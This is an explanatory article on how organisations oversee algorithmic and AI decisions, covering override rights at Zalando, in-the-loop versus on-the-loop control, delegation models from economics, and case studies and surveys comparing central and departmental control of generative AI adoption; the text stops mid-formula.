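# Human oversight of algorithmic decisions in organisations: when central control helps and when it harms adoption and quality

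## Who can control an algorithmic decision

Human oversight of algorithmic decisions means that people monitor, correct or limit what software decides. An algorithmic decision is any decision that software makes or recommends, whether it uses a simple scoring rule or a current AI model. Retailers use such software to set prices and order stock, employers to sort job applications, courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and office staff to draft text. Each organisation must choose who makes the final decision: a central office, the department that does the work, the person who looks at the individual case, or the software itself. This choice affects both adoption (whether people use the system) and quality (whether the decisions are right), and one can improve without the other.

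The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as requiring at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) adds that oversight must be deliberate, meaning that someone has to assign the role and train the person who fills it. Neither definition specifies who grants the power to intervene or who chooses to use the system, and different people often hold these powers.

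### Three levels of control

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes who can change an algorithm's discounts at Zalando, a European fashion retailer. Software prices most of Zalando's goods, roughly by forecasting how many items will sell at each possible discount and choosing a discount for each country. It might choose 20 per cent off a pair of men's boots in Germany and full price in Spain. These discounts take effect unless someone changes them. A category manager, who looks after one part of the range, can override the software by replacing its discount with another, such as 40 per cent off the boots in every country. A pricing manager in each country then accepts or rejects these overrides in batches that can hold thousands of products. The pricing manager checks only whether the overall level of discounting suits the country's targets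 and does not judge individual products.

People on the spot can control individual decisions. The argument for letting them do so is that they may have private information, meaning relevant knowledge that is missing from the algorithm's data and unknown to head office. A category manager may notice that tall boots are going out of fashion weeks before the sales figures show it, and Huelden and colleagues point out that such knowledge is hard to turn into data. But managers also told the researchers that they simply distrusted the algorithm, and overconfidence can also lead a manager to override it. From the outside, such an override looks the same as one based on knowledge.

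Someone else has to decide whether category managers may override at all, how often, in which direction and with whose approval. In a retailer, this control over the rules would usually belong to a head of pricing or a pricing committee, who need not look at individual products. The override right is the permission they grant, with any limits they put on it. At Zalando, for instance, managers could lower the software's price but not raise it. Such rules can be detailed. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that organisations write the power to override into the reviewer's task description, record and analyse every override, cap the reviewer's workload per shift, and let reviewers halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

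Oversight can have almost no effect when the overseers cannot override decisions. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school-leavers' grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to EDPS the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

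The remaining level is control over which AI tools and uses the organisation allows. For the boots, this covers whether software should price footwear at all, which forecasting system the company buys or builds, and whether a category manager may paste sales figures into a public chatbot for a second opinion on the discount. A board, an AI committee or the legal and IT departments would normally decide these questions. Gaube and colleagues give a hospital example in which a radiologist changes the AI tool's report on one patient's scan, while a governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients and a clinical lead can suspend it for a whole class of conditions.

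Reviewers' overrides also give a committee information about the system. If reviewers must step in constantly, the fault probably lies with the system, and the EDPS checklist advises against putting such a system into use until its makers have fixed it. The committee can act on that advice only if somebody has recorded the overrides.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose distinguishing the two by whether the process would still produce a decision if the person did nothing. If it would, the person is on the loop; otherwise, they are in the loop.

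An influential older scale of automation puts only one small step between a computer that acts if a human approves and one that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux regard the two as different in kind. The difference matters in practice because, when an overloaded reviewer falls behind, decisions that need approval wait, while those subject only to a veto take effect unchecked.

Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on the decision. The category manager is on the loop for the software's discount, because the boots go on sale at 20 per cent off if the manager does nothing. The country's pricing manager is in the loop for the category manager's override, because the 40 per cent discount never reaches the shop without approval. Baum and Laux make the same point with a car that needs the driver to confirm each lane change but chooses its own route. The car's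 emergency brake works too fast for anyone to correct, but a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count setting such limits as a form of being on the loop, which they call anticipatory. It belongs with control over the rules rather than over the single decision.

The term *human in the loop* is used loosely, however, and often covers any arrangement in which a person could intervene. The guidance page *Human Agency and Oversight* describes it as the capability for human intervention in every decision, and lists "human in command" as a third approach. A manager who may veto a price but never has to look at it would fit that description of human in the loop. Two organisations that both report a human in the loop may therefore have quite different arrangements.

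Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee their attention. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a person who must sign off on a decision is in the loop even if signing off has become routine. The EDPS warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes, partly because reviewers may fear the consequences of overruling a system that later proves right.

Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected to move towards a human on the loop. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. In the defence case among the interviews, national law rules this out because it requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. Other laws impose a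 wider duty of oversight.

### Where authority sits in the organisation

Under central control, one office or committee decides which AI tools and uses the organisation allows, and on what terms. Under department control, each department or team chooses its own. In a hybrid model, a central office sets common rules and supplies shared tools, and departments choose the uses.

Few large organisations control AI in the same way throughout. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, studied a multinational with more than 50 business units, each with its own data infrastructure and authority over AI. The group had issued a charter of principles that formally applied to every unit, but in 2024 it was still developing the means to check compliance. Units interpreted the principles differently, so some tested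 their models for fairness while others looked only at performance. Yet the units had developed more than half of their AI systems jointly with the group. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, *The state of AI*, organisations often kept risk, compliance and data governance fully central, while they more often ran technical staffing and the adoption of AI tools on a hybrid or partly central basis.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues argue for combining central control with some independence, because they think a single ethics board becomes a bottleneck and full independence leaves safeguards uneven. They used interviews, written answers and documents but did not measure how well any system performed, so their evidence supports their account of these problems better than their proposed solution.

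Who chooses a department's software is a separate question from how much human oversight the software gets. A head office can forbid overrides, so that boots sell everywhere at the software's price, or require a manager to sign off every discount. A footwear department that runs its own affairs can also forbid overrides because it trusts the software, or insist on checking each price before it goes live. People tend to confuse the two questions because a ban on overrides does centralise control in one respect. It moves control from the category managers to whoever configures the software, often a central team, and the managers' knowledge of boots no longer affects the price. But even if overrides lower profit in a company, that does not mean its head office should choose every department's tools.

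### Measuring adoption and quality

The most direct measure of adoption is the share of decisions that people make with the system, or leave as the system made them. The figure depends on what one counts. Huelden and colleagues report that overrides at Zalando made up about 7 per cent of daily price observations but about 15 per cent of revenue, so managers were overriding prices on products that brought in more revenue than average. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a retailer whose software flagged slow-selling products for removal from the shelves. The buyers rejected its choices more than half the time. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the retailer's covers only the products the software flagged, while Zalando's covers every price.

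Nearly nine in ten respondents to the survey in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) said that their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function, and 44 per cent said that it is scaling AI across the enterprise. These figures measure adoption by organisation, so an organisation can count towards both even if its staff ignore the software in most of their decisions.

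Quality takes a different measure in each kind of work. For prices it is usually profit. Where the right answer comes to light later, as with a diagnosis, it is the error rate, the share of decisions that were wrong. For casework in an office or a public agency it may be the share of cases that staff finish on time. Behind every measure stands somebody's choice of goal, and sometimes the choice is explicit. The tool that Zalando uses for sales campaigns, as Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, explain, picks for each product the discount *d* that maximises

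LTP(*d*) + α · NMV(*d*)

where LTP is long-term profit, NMV is net merchandise value (roughly, revenue after returns and sales tax) and α is a weight that the company's staff choose. A higher α brings deeper discounts, with more revenue now and less profit later. Forty per cent off the boots can thus be the right decision at one value of α and a mistake at another, with the forecast unchanged.

The EDPS checklist suggests tracking how often reviewers override the software and what share of its errors they detect. The override rate means little without the detection rate. Suppose software sets 1,000 discounts and gets 100 of them wrong, and two managers each override 70, a rate of 7 per cent. One manager corrects 60 errors and spoils 10 good prices, which leaves 50 errors. The other corrects 10 and spoils 60, which leaves 150, more than if nobody had reviewed them.

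### Why randomised experiments carry most weight

Comparing organisations that chose different arrangements cannot easily show which works best, because the organisations also differ in much else. Tinkoff and colleagues compare 92 "high performers", respondents who credit AI with at least 5 per cent of their organisation's operating profit and with significant value, with 1,429 others. The high performers were more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output. But nearly three-quarters of them had also fundamentally redesigned their workflows, against a quarter of the rest, and they were twice as likely to report committed senior leaders and more than twice as likely to spend over 15 per cent of their technology budget on AI. Any of these differences could explain the profit, which respondents estimated themselves. Comparisons of central and department control have the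 same problem, because organisations that centralise may well be larger or more heavily regulated. Size is itself linked to adoption. In organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 54 per cent of respondents reported scaling AI across the enterprise, against a third in smaller ones.

Studying a single company does not remove the problem, because managers choose which decisions to override. If boots that a manager discounted earn less than other boots, the discount may have reduced their earnings, or the manager may have discounted them because they were already selling badly.

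A randomised experiment breaks this link by letting chance decide where a rule applies. When chance picks the products whose overrides take effect, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so a later gap in profit reflects the overrides. The retailer with the reluctant buyers wanted to know whether they were acting on pride or private information, so the researchers Kushwaha and Kesavan designed an experiment in which the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores but not in others.

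Shoppers who find one pair of boots at full price may buy a similar pair at a discount, which would distort a comparison between the two. Huelden and colleagues therefore assigned each cluster of similar products to a single experimental condition. In their first trial, they also kept the category managers unaware of the experiment so that the managers could not change their behaviour in response.

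Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a rule even more cleanly. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) had participants set prices for a firm and choose at the start of each period whether to use an algorithm. One group could override its recommendations at any time, while in the other the algorithm, once chosen, set all prices until the period ended. A difference in how often the groups chose the algorithm can therefore be attributed to the right to override. The experiment was less realistic than a workplace, however, because participants had no shop, stock or reputation among colleagues to protect.

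Experiments in working companies are limited by their length. Huelden and colleagues ran theirs for 15 and 13 days, long enough to see sales respond to a price but too short to learn whether managers stop watching fashion trends once their overrides no longer count. The level of control also limits what experiments can test. A company can easily randomise which overrides take effect, but it has only one head office and cannot randomly centralise half of itself, so evidence on who should choose the tools relies more on surveys and case studies. Researchers can still give a centrally written rule to some employees or teams and withhold it from others.

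## Central control of AI use or experiments by departments

Much of the reasoning about who should choose a company's AI tools comes from economists, who studied the underlying problem long before AI. The people closest to the work know things that a good decision depends on, while central managers can better see how the decision affects everyone else. Recent studies describe how companies that introduced generative AI dealt with this problem.

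### Knowledge that head office lacks

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning of the economy. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had proposed that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets efficiently. As Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) recount in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek replied that no board could ever have that information, because much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which lorry will travel half empty, and a merchant knows of spare stock that could cover an interruption in supply. Such knowledge may be out of date before it reaches the centre, and people cannot always put what they know into words. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide.

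The argument also applies within a single company. An insurer's claims department knows which letters take its staff longest to write and which forms always arrive incomplete. A central AI team that asks for this private information will get it late and in simplified form.

The need for coordination, however, favours central control. If the claims and sales departments each choose their own chatbot, a customer may get two different answers to one question. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also calculate that coordination requires *n* links if *n* departments each report to a centre, but *n*(*n* − 1), counting each direction separately, if every department must settle matters directly with every other. For 20 departments, that is 20 links compared with 380.

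### When delegation costs less than central control

A simple model makes the two considerations comparable. Suppose that each department of a company hands some share of its customers' enquiries to a chatbot. The share that is best for the company, θ, differs between departments. Each department knows its own θ but prefers θ + *b*. It may want a larger share because the savings go into its own budget, while a separate team handles complaints about the chatbot. Head office has no such bias, but it knows only the mean and variance, *s*², of θ across departments. The company's loss is proportional to the square of the error, so a share that is 20 percentage points off causes four times the loss of one that is 10 points off.

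If head office sets the share, its best choice is the average, and its expected loss is

E[(average − θ)²] = *s*²

If the department decides, it misses the best share by *b* every time, and the loss is *b*². Its choice may also harm other departments in ways that the bias does not capture, for instance if it buys a system that leaks customer data or does not connect with theirs. Writing *H* for that harm, delegation is better when

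*b*² + *H* < *s*²

If the best share varies between departments with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each department wants a share 10 points above its best, head office loses 225 by deciding for everyone and 100 by delegating. If the departments' separate systems also cause harm that adds 150 to the loss, the loss from delegating rises to 250 and central control becomes slightly better.

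A company can change these quantities, and so improve either arrangement, without changing who decides. If head office collects records that explain 60 per cent of the variation between departments, its remaining uncertainty falls from 225 to 90, and it should decide even if *H* is zero. If it also charges departments for the complaints that their chatbots cause, the bias might fall from 10 points to 5 and the loss from delegation from 100 to 25, which would make delegation the better choice again.

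The model can understate the losses from both central control and delegation. It assumes that head office wants exactly what is best for the company, but a committee of lawyers and security staff may get the blame for a data leak and no credit for time saved. If that leads the committee to set the share 10 points too low, the loss from central control rises from 225 to 325. The model also assumes that departments know what is best for them, which is doubtful when a technology is new. In early 2023, a claims department could describe its letters precisely without knowing whether a language model would write them well. If the department's own uncertainty has variance *u*², the loss from delegation is *b*² + *u*² + *H*. Trials reduce *u*², which gives the company a reason to let departments experiment. If departments report what they learn, the trials also reduce head office's uncertainty.

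### Formal and real authority

A central committee that must approve every AI project may still leave the actual decisions to departments. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The committee has formal authority. But if it knows little about a department's work, such as claims handling, and thinks the department's interests are close enough to the company's, it usually does best to accept the department's proposal, so the department has real authority.

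In Aghion and Tirole's model, both the superior and the subordinate can put effort into finding out which projects are good. The more the superior investigates, the more likely they are to overrule the subordinate, and the less reason the subordinate has to investigate. A superior who gives up formal authority therefore loses some control but encourages initiative. Having too many subordinates to supervise closely has a similar effect, because subordinates can see that interference will be rare. For AI projects, this implies that a committee that examines each proposal in detail may receive fewer well-researched proposals.

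Head office could also keep the decision and simply ask the department what it knows. Wouter Dessein analysed this option in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). A department that wants more chatbot use than head office does has a reason to exaggerate its needs. Head office expects this and discounts what it hears, so only vague reports are believable. In the standard case, where θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a report that can place θ in one of *N* ranges leaves head office with an expected loss of

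1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3

With a bias of 0.1, head office can learn at most whether θ is low or high (*N* = 2). Its loss is then about 0.031, compared with *b*², or 0.010, under delegation. In this case delegation is better whenever the reports carry any information, because with two or more ranges the second term is at least *b*². Delegation becomes worse only when the bias exceeds about 0.29, and by then the reports already carry no information. Dessein concluded more generally that a superior should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the superior's uncertainty.

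This applies to reports that head office cannot check. If a department runs its pilot on a company platform, head office can look at the usage logs and error counts, which makes it harder for the department to exaggerate. Dessein's comparison also leaves out harm to other departments, one of the main reasons companies set up AI committees.

### Whether automation moves authority to the centre

Automation changes this trade-off. *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority* (Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim, 2019) models a firm with an established division and a newer one, with Ford's petrol and electric cars as the example. The firm makes one decision that affects both, such as how far to favour electric cars in the research budget. Only the manager of the electric division knows how much the market is changing, but this manager gives profit from petrol cars a weight *w* below 1, while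 head office weighs both divisions equally. Automation keeps a task's output steady whatever the budget decision. Head office can automate work equal to a share *z* of one division's tasks, and chooses where to do so.

A head office that makes the budget decision itself puts all its automation into the electric division, because its lack of knowledge does harm there. A head office that delegates the decision automates the petrol division instead, to protect it from the manager's bias. Two firms with the same technology can therefore automate different divisions, depending on who makes the budget decision.

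Dogan and colleagues also worked out which arrangement earns more. Central control is better when

*z* ≥ 3 − 1/*w*

For a manager with *w* = 0.4, this means that head office should take the decision back once it can automate half of a division's tasks. Central control is better at any level of automation if *w* is below a third, and delegation is always better if *w* is above a half. Automation therefore favours centralisation, but it changes the answer only for managers with moderate bias. The formulas also show that the choice can make little difference. At *w* = 0.4 without automation, the expected loss is about 0.197 under delegation and 0.208 under central control, relative to what high productivity adds to a division without automation. With *z* = 0.8, the figures are 0.059 and 0.058. Automation removes about 70 per cent of the loss in both cases, and the two losses then differ by about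 1 per cent.

In this model, the manager loses authority because the firm automates subordinates' work, not the manager's own. Dogan and colleagues then let the manager report to head office before the decision. This makes central control more attractive, but head office learns less from the reports as it automates more of the electric division, because automation there widens its disagreement with the manager. The model has not been fitted to data from real firms. It also assumes that automation makes output more predictable, which fits a welding robot better than a chatbot whose answers vary.

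Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe two ways in which AI could move authority to the centre. It can turn local knowledge into records that head office can copy, for instance by learning from transcripts how experienced staff handle a call. It can also process far more information at once than a group of managers can. In their example of a café chain, a local manager who knows the neighbourhood's tastes should own the shop as long as that knowledge cannot be transferred, because ownership gives the manager more reason to keep learning. Once head office can hold the knowledge too, coordination again becomes a reason for central ownership.

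They derive a condition for when central ownership is certain to be better. Let λ be how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when the centre coordinates the units, and let *a* be the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could earn without head office. With *N* units, of which head office has the capacity to process *K*, central ownership is better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *a*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

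With 20 cafés and *a* = 0.2, if head office can follow only five cafés, coordination must make effort almost five times as valuable for the condition to hold. If AI lets head office follow all 20, coordination need only make effort about 22 per cent more valuable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can be better even where it fails.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's historical examples predate current AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies ran a system at headquarters that told each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that the manager's job was to carry out the plan. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central category managers came to decide which items each store would stock. These cases show that technology can remove local discretion,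 but they come from firms that set out to remove it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the growing market share of large retailers, though a large firm may still leave many decisions to its branches. They leave to future research whether firms that adopt AI then centralise decisions. The slides that Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) presented at an economics workshop list OpenAI, which sells AI, as one of Hitzig's affiliations.

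They also name several forces that favour local decisions. AI may do badly on rare cases with little data, some information is available only to the person present, and the law may require human judgement. Local decisions can be especially valuable during turbulence and innovation, which describes most companies' early years with generative AI. And if head office's own knowledge becomes easy to copy, it can be shared with departments, making delegation work where it previously did not.

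Evidence from Switzerland fits that last possibility. Lehmann (2026), in *HR analytics*, studied firms that analyse data about their employees to support decisions about them, for example to forecast staffing needs or find out why people resign. In theory, this could lead firms to centralise decisions or to delegate them. Head office learns more about local conditions, which favours centralising, but local staff may learn more too. It also becomes easier to see whether employees act in the company's interest, which makes it safer to give them freedom. In a survey of almost 500 firms, Lehmann found that those using HR analytics delegated more. Strategic decisions moved from top to middle management, and employees without managerial duties made more of the operational ones. The difference was mainly in decisions about planning work, defining tasks and investing.

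Lehmann compared firms that use HR analytics with firms that do not, giving more weight to those that resembled the other group in size, industry, technology, strategy and culture. This removes the influence of differences the survey recorded, but firms that already trusted their staff may still have been keener to give them data, in ways a questionnaire about culture would miss. HR analytics is also a broad category, ranging from simple dashboards to software that manages people by algorithm. Lehmann notes that studies of algorithmic management, including Labro, Lang and Omartian (2023) on predictive analytics, sometimes find the opposite, and concludes that the effect depends on the type of technology. The resulting advice is to share the data with employees quickly and to use tools that support decisions without fully automating them.

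### How large companies introduced generative AI

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed companies as they chose between central and department control of AI. For *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), they interviewed AI leaders at more than 20 companies between 2023 and 2025 and held meetings with more than 50 organisations. Most were large, established firms in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. The interviewees were often managers rather than the staff whose work had changed, so the study is better evidence of what companies intended and tried than of what employees did. Google, which sells generative AI, helped fund the study.

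Armstrong and Shah found three approaches to AI use in companies. In the top-down approach, which corresponds to central control, a committee or AI team collects possible uses, chooses among them and builds or buys the tools. In the bottom-up approach, which corresponds to department control but often goes further, the company gives individual employees access and some training, and they work out what to do with it. The third is a hybrid, often with a "center of excellence" that supports users across the company. Many companies combined these approaches.

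Unlike earlier business software, generative AI is available to anyone without the company's help. Some companies bought a company-wide tool because they assumed that employees were already using public ones, a practice known as shadow AI. Access to public tools weakened head office's bargaining position, an effect that the delegation models leave out. Head office's decision was less about whether to delegate than about whether employees would use the company's platform or an outside one.

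### Lambda's open platform and its committee

The Fortune 500 insurer that Armstrong and Shah call Lambda used both approaches at once. It had a large data science team years before generative AI appeared. In April 2023 its executives told that team to build, by 1 May, a secure platform on which employees could use generative AI with the company's own data. Thousands of employees were soon using it, after a ten-minute tutorial on secure use.

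Lambda's data scientists opened the platform because they lacked the expertise to foresee how their colleagues could best use it. In the model, their *s*² was very large. They also limited *H*, since a secure platform keeps confidential data inside the company whatever employees ask it to do. Central control of the tool thus made it less risky to let employees choose how to use it.

Meanwhile, senior leaders worked with managers to find uses for AI in the company's main tasks. They asked for ideas that fitted company priorities, and a "responsible AI committee" reviewed the proposals for likely financial effect and fit with regulations and the company's AI principles. Employees proposed more than 300 uses in 2023, and about 30 became live applications. Many of the companies in the study also gathered a wide range of proposals and then kept only a few.

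A selection rate of one in ten does not show whether the committee chose well, which depends on what the other 270 proposals would have achieved. Some may have duplicated each other, and some may have become everyday uses of the open platform, which didn't require the committee's permission. A committee learns about the bad projects it approves because it sees them fail, but it rarely learns about the good ones it rejects. Lambda could have found out by randomly selecting a few rejected proposals for a small trial.

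Bottom-up use also produced ideas that a committee would probably have missed. At a manufacturer that the study calls Phi, a mechanical engineer had struggled to learn to program the electronics in prototypes, partly because people in online forums were rude to beginners. A generative AI coding tool solved the problem, and the engineer's approach became a model within the firm. But a discovery like this helps other departments only if someone notices it and passes it on. Armstrong and Shah therefore argue that open experimentation still needs a central team, or some other mechanism, to identify what works.

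### What a central office does

A central AI office typically keeps an inventory of the AI in use, approves new uses, supplies shared tools and stops projects that are not working. Each task can save departments effort or take up their time.

Without an inventory, a company cannot tell whether two departments are paying for the same tool, or whom to warn when a tool fails. In the group of more than 50 business units that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues studied, units sometimes dealt with AI incidents internally without telling anyone else, and high-risk projects often had no single route for raising concerns with more senior staff. The researchers recommend that a group put visibility before control, meaning that it should know where its units use AI, who evaluates it and how, without prescribing every process. This adds paperwork, which they propose to limit with standard templates. Five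 of the paper's nine authors work at the luxury group LVMH, and the company under study initiated the assessment, so the proposal comes partly from people with a stake in it.

An inventory built from proposals will also be incomplete. Armstrong and Shah describe three kinds of AI use that companies had settled into: projects run by the organisation, employees' individual use of a general platform, and AI features in software the company already had, such as the sales system Salesforce. No one decides to adopt these features, which can arrive with an ordinary update. Departments may not know they are using AI, so the central office would have to ask software suppliers about these features.

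Approval is the step most likely to cause delay. At Lambda's rate of 300 proposals a year, a committee that met monthly would have 25 to review at each meeting. Even with no backlog, a proposal would wait about two weeks on average for the next meeting. In a two-hour session each would get less than five minutes, so the committee would depend on the department's own account, and real authority would return to the department, as Aghion and Tirole described. Central control would then add delay without much scrutiny. If the committee spent longer on each proposal and handled only 20 a month, 60 would be waiting at the end of the year, a three-month queue.

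Jafari Meimandi and colleagues suggest a checklist that picks out high-risk uses. If one proposal in five went to the committee, the committee would see five a month and could spend over 20 minutes on each, while departments decided the rest under common minimum rules. The checklist must be good at recognising risk, because a dangerous use that it marks as harmless gets no central review. Departments that fill it in themselves also have an incentive to play down the risk, much like the incentive to exaggerate that Dessein analysed.

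Shared tools offer the clearest saving, since one secure platform can replace dozens of separate contracts and security reviews. They help less when they do not fit the work. The business units that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues studied had group-made tools for testing fairness and explaining a model's output, but teams often could not tell which measures mattered for a given use. Teams adopted central guidance mainly where they had good personal relationships or a local enthusiast. The researchers recommend building the fairness and explanation tools into the platforms teams already use, and giving units a way to report when a group tool does not suit them.

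Gamma, a real estate company in the MIT study, had a similar problem when it tested tools on its most successful brokers. These brokers had long experience and many contacts, and their needs differed from those of less experienced brokers, who seemed to have more to gain. A central team that designs for the keenest users may build something that most departments do not want.

Central teams can also spend effort building tools that the market will soon supply. A staffing company in the study built its own generator of job descriptions to gain experience with the technology, although it expected to be able to buy one more cheaply before long. Over time, most of the companies became less willing to build tools and more willing to buy them. Buying may be quicker for a department waiting for the central developers, but the company then needs someone to check what the supplier does with its data.

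Stopping projects frees money and staff for better ones, and departments may be slow to stop a project when they have staked their reputation on it. But there is also a danger of stopping too soon. At Bristol Myers Squibb, a pharmaceutical company, an early attempt to use generative AI to speed up applications for drug approval failed, and the team was ready to shelve it. The company then set up a programme that helped teams improve their AI applications in two-week rounds, and the work continued until the tool was ready for use. Armstrong and Shah found that the AI applications that lasted had often needed this kind of persistence. These applications also often combined several technologies and addressed a problem that the organisation had wanted to solve before generative AI came along. This does not establish that persistence causes success, because the study covered a small number of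 cases and companies persist longest with what they already believe in.

### Comparing the returns

The MIT study gives no figure for whether top-down projects or bottom-up use earns more, and the two are difficult to compare. Companies first judged their AI tools by the number of employees using them, but after about a year finance departments began to ask for returns. Companies can estimate the return on a top-down project because a committee has often scored its expected benefit in advance. But Armstrong and Shah found no company with a method of assessing the value of bottom-up use. Companies treated the subscriptions as a running cost, much like providing staff with up-to-date computers.

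This gap biases comparisons in favour of central projects. Suppose a company gains $2 million a year from 30 approved applications and $3 million from thousands of small uses on an open platform. A manager asked about returns would report the $2 million, which appears on a scorecard, and could only guess at the rest. Central control would look better even though most of the benefit came from the departments. The error can also favour departments, because some individual uses waste time or cause costly mistakes that nobody records.

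Time savings are an unreliable measure of what a company gains from AI. Companies often told the MIT researchers that a tool had cut the time for a task by some percentage, but a company gains only if employees do something useful with the saved time. One manufacturer stopped looking for productivity gains from individual AI applications because demand, the team's skill and the supply chain also affected productivity. It looked instead at what its workers could do that they could not do before.

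Surveys by consultancies also carry a conflict of interest. McKinsey, whose 2025 survey recorded which AI functions organisations keep central, sells advice on how to organise them. Its figures may still be correct, but a claim that one organisational model yields a higher return needs particular care when the surveying firm would be paid to set up that model. Such a claim should come with the number of respondents, a definition of each model, and a statement of who calculated the returns. If the respondents estimated the returns themselves, as in the comparison of high performers by Tinkoff and colleagues, an executive who set up a central AI office is judging the result of their own decision.

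A large group could produce better evidence by introducing a central approval rule in some business units before others. With 50 units, it could open a shared platform to all of them and randomly choose 25 that may start new projects without central approval for the first six months. It could then compare how many projects each half started, how many were still in use a year later, and how many caused incidents. Communication between units would make the difference harder to detect, and the group would have to measure small everyday uses as carefully as approved projects.

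## How central rules affect employees' use of AI

US firms in general show the same mix of top-down and bottom-up use of AI that the MIT researchers found in large companies. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, measured both with questions added to a US Census Bureau survey of businesses. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing, and workers used it in their own tasks in 23 per cent of firms. In at least about 5 per cent of firms, workers were using AI although the firm had not adopted it for any function. Some other firms had adopted AI although none of their workers used it for a task. A rule about which functions may adopt AI does not cover workers' individual use, such as pasting a letter into a chatbot.

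Estimates of AI adoption vary widely with whom a survey asks and what it counts. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compared three US surveys from late 2025. About 18 per cent of firms reported using AI, but 41 per cent of individuals said they used generative AI for work, and answers from senior leaders implied that 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures differ partly because most firms are small and AI is most common in large ones. In the Census study, the 23 per cent of firms whose workers used AI accounted for 41 per cent of employment. Firm surveys can also miss AI use that the respondent doesn't know about.

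### Clear strategy and strict control

*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses repeated surveys of more than 30,000 US employees by the polling company Gallup, where Makridis also works. The share who used AI at least a few times a week rose from 9.7 per cent in 2023 to 27.4 per cent in early 2026. Employees who said their organisation had communicated a clear plan or strategy for integrating AI into its business practices were about 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users, after allowing for demographic differences and for how they rated their workplace.

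Strategy may not explain all of the 27 points. The estimate does not hold industry or occupation constant, and about 60 per cent of employees in technology used AI frequently, against 15 per cent in hospitality. Senior leaders, who know the company's plans best, were about twice as likely as employees without managerial duties to be frequent users. People who use AI every day also have more reason to notice an announcement about it. Employees who had recently received meaningful feedback were more likely to report a clear strategy, so Makridis suggests that people infer the strategy more from how their managers communicate than from formal policy. Two colleagues under the same written policy could therefore disagree about whether the strategy is clear.

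Among employees who reported no clear strategy, frequent AI users scored 0.115 standard deviations higher on burnout than people who rarely or never used AI. This difference is small, enough to move an average employee from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. Among those who reported a strategy, the difference was only about 0.04. The contrast was larger for engagement, a measure of how involved employees feel in their work. Compared with people who rarely or never used AI, frequent users scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher if they reported a clear strategy and about the same if they did not.

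Makridis then compared each employee with the same employee at other times. This removes the influence of lasting traits such as ambition, which might make someone both keener on AI and happier at work. The extra engagement associated with having a strategy shrank from 0.213 to 0.064 standard deviations, and the link with lower burnout disappeared, so some of the original pattern reflected lasting differences between employees. The comparison cannot remove influences that change over time. For example, a good new manager might explain the AI plan and also make the job less exhausting.

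Employees who changed employer offer another test, because a new job can change the whole working environment at once. Among them, frequent use without a clear strategy was associated with 0.272 standard deviations more burnout, and a clear strategy offset 0.234 of that. But people choose their new employers, and a move can change pay and workload along with the AI strategy. The sample was also small (under 4,000 observations), and Makridis inferred job changes from falls in reported tenure. The two designs give different results for burnout, so the evidence that a strategy prevents it is weak. Both designs concern how people feel about their work, while the 27-point difference in use comes from the pooled comparison, which Makridis describes as descriptive.

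A clear strategy is also different from strict control. A company can clearly state a strict rule, such as "use only our chatbot, and only for internal documents", or a loose one, such as "use any tool, but never enter customer data". Either kind of rule can also be left unclear. The Gallup question did not measure how strict the rules were, and employees at a company that bans AI would probably answer that it has no plan for integrating the technology. The insurer Lambda kept central control of its platform but let thousands of employees choose what to do with it.

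Makridis's model of the decision helps to separate the two. An employee chooses the share *a* of tasks to do with AI so as to maximise

*a* · *B*(*E*, *S*) − *c*(*a*; θ)

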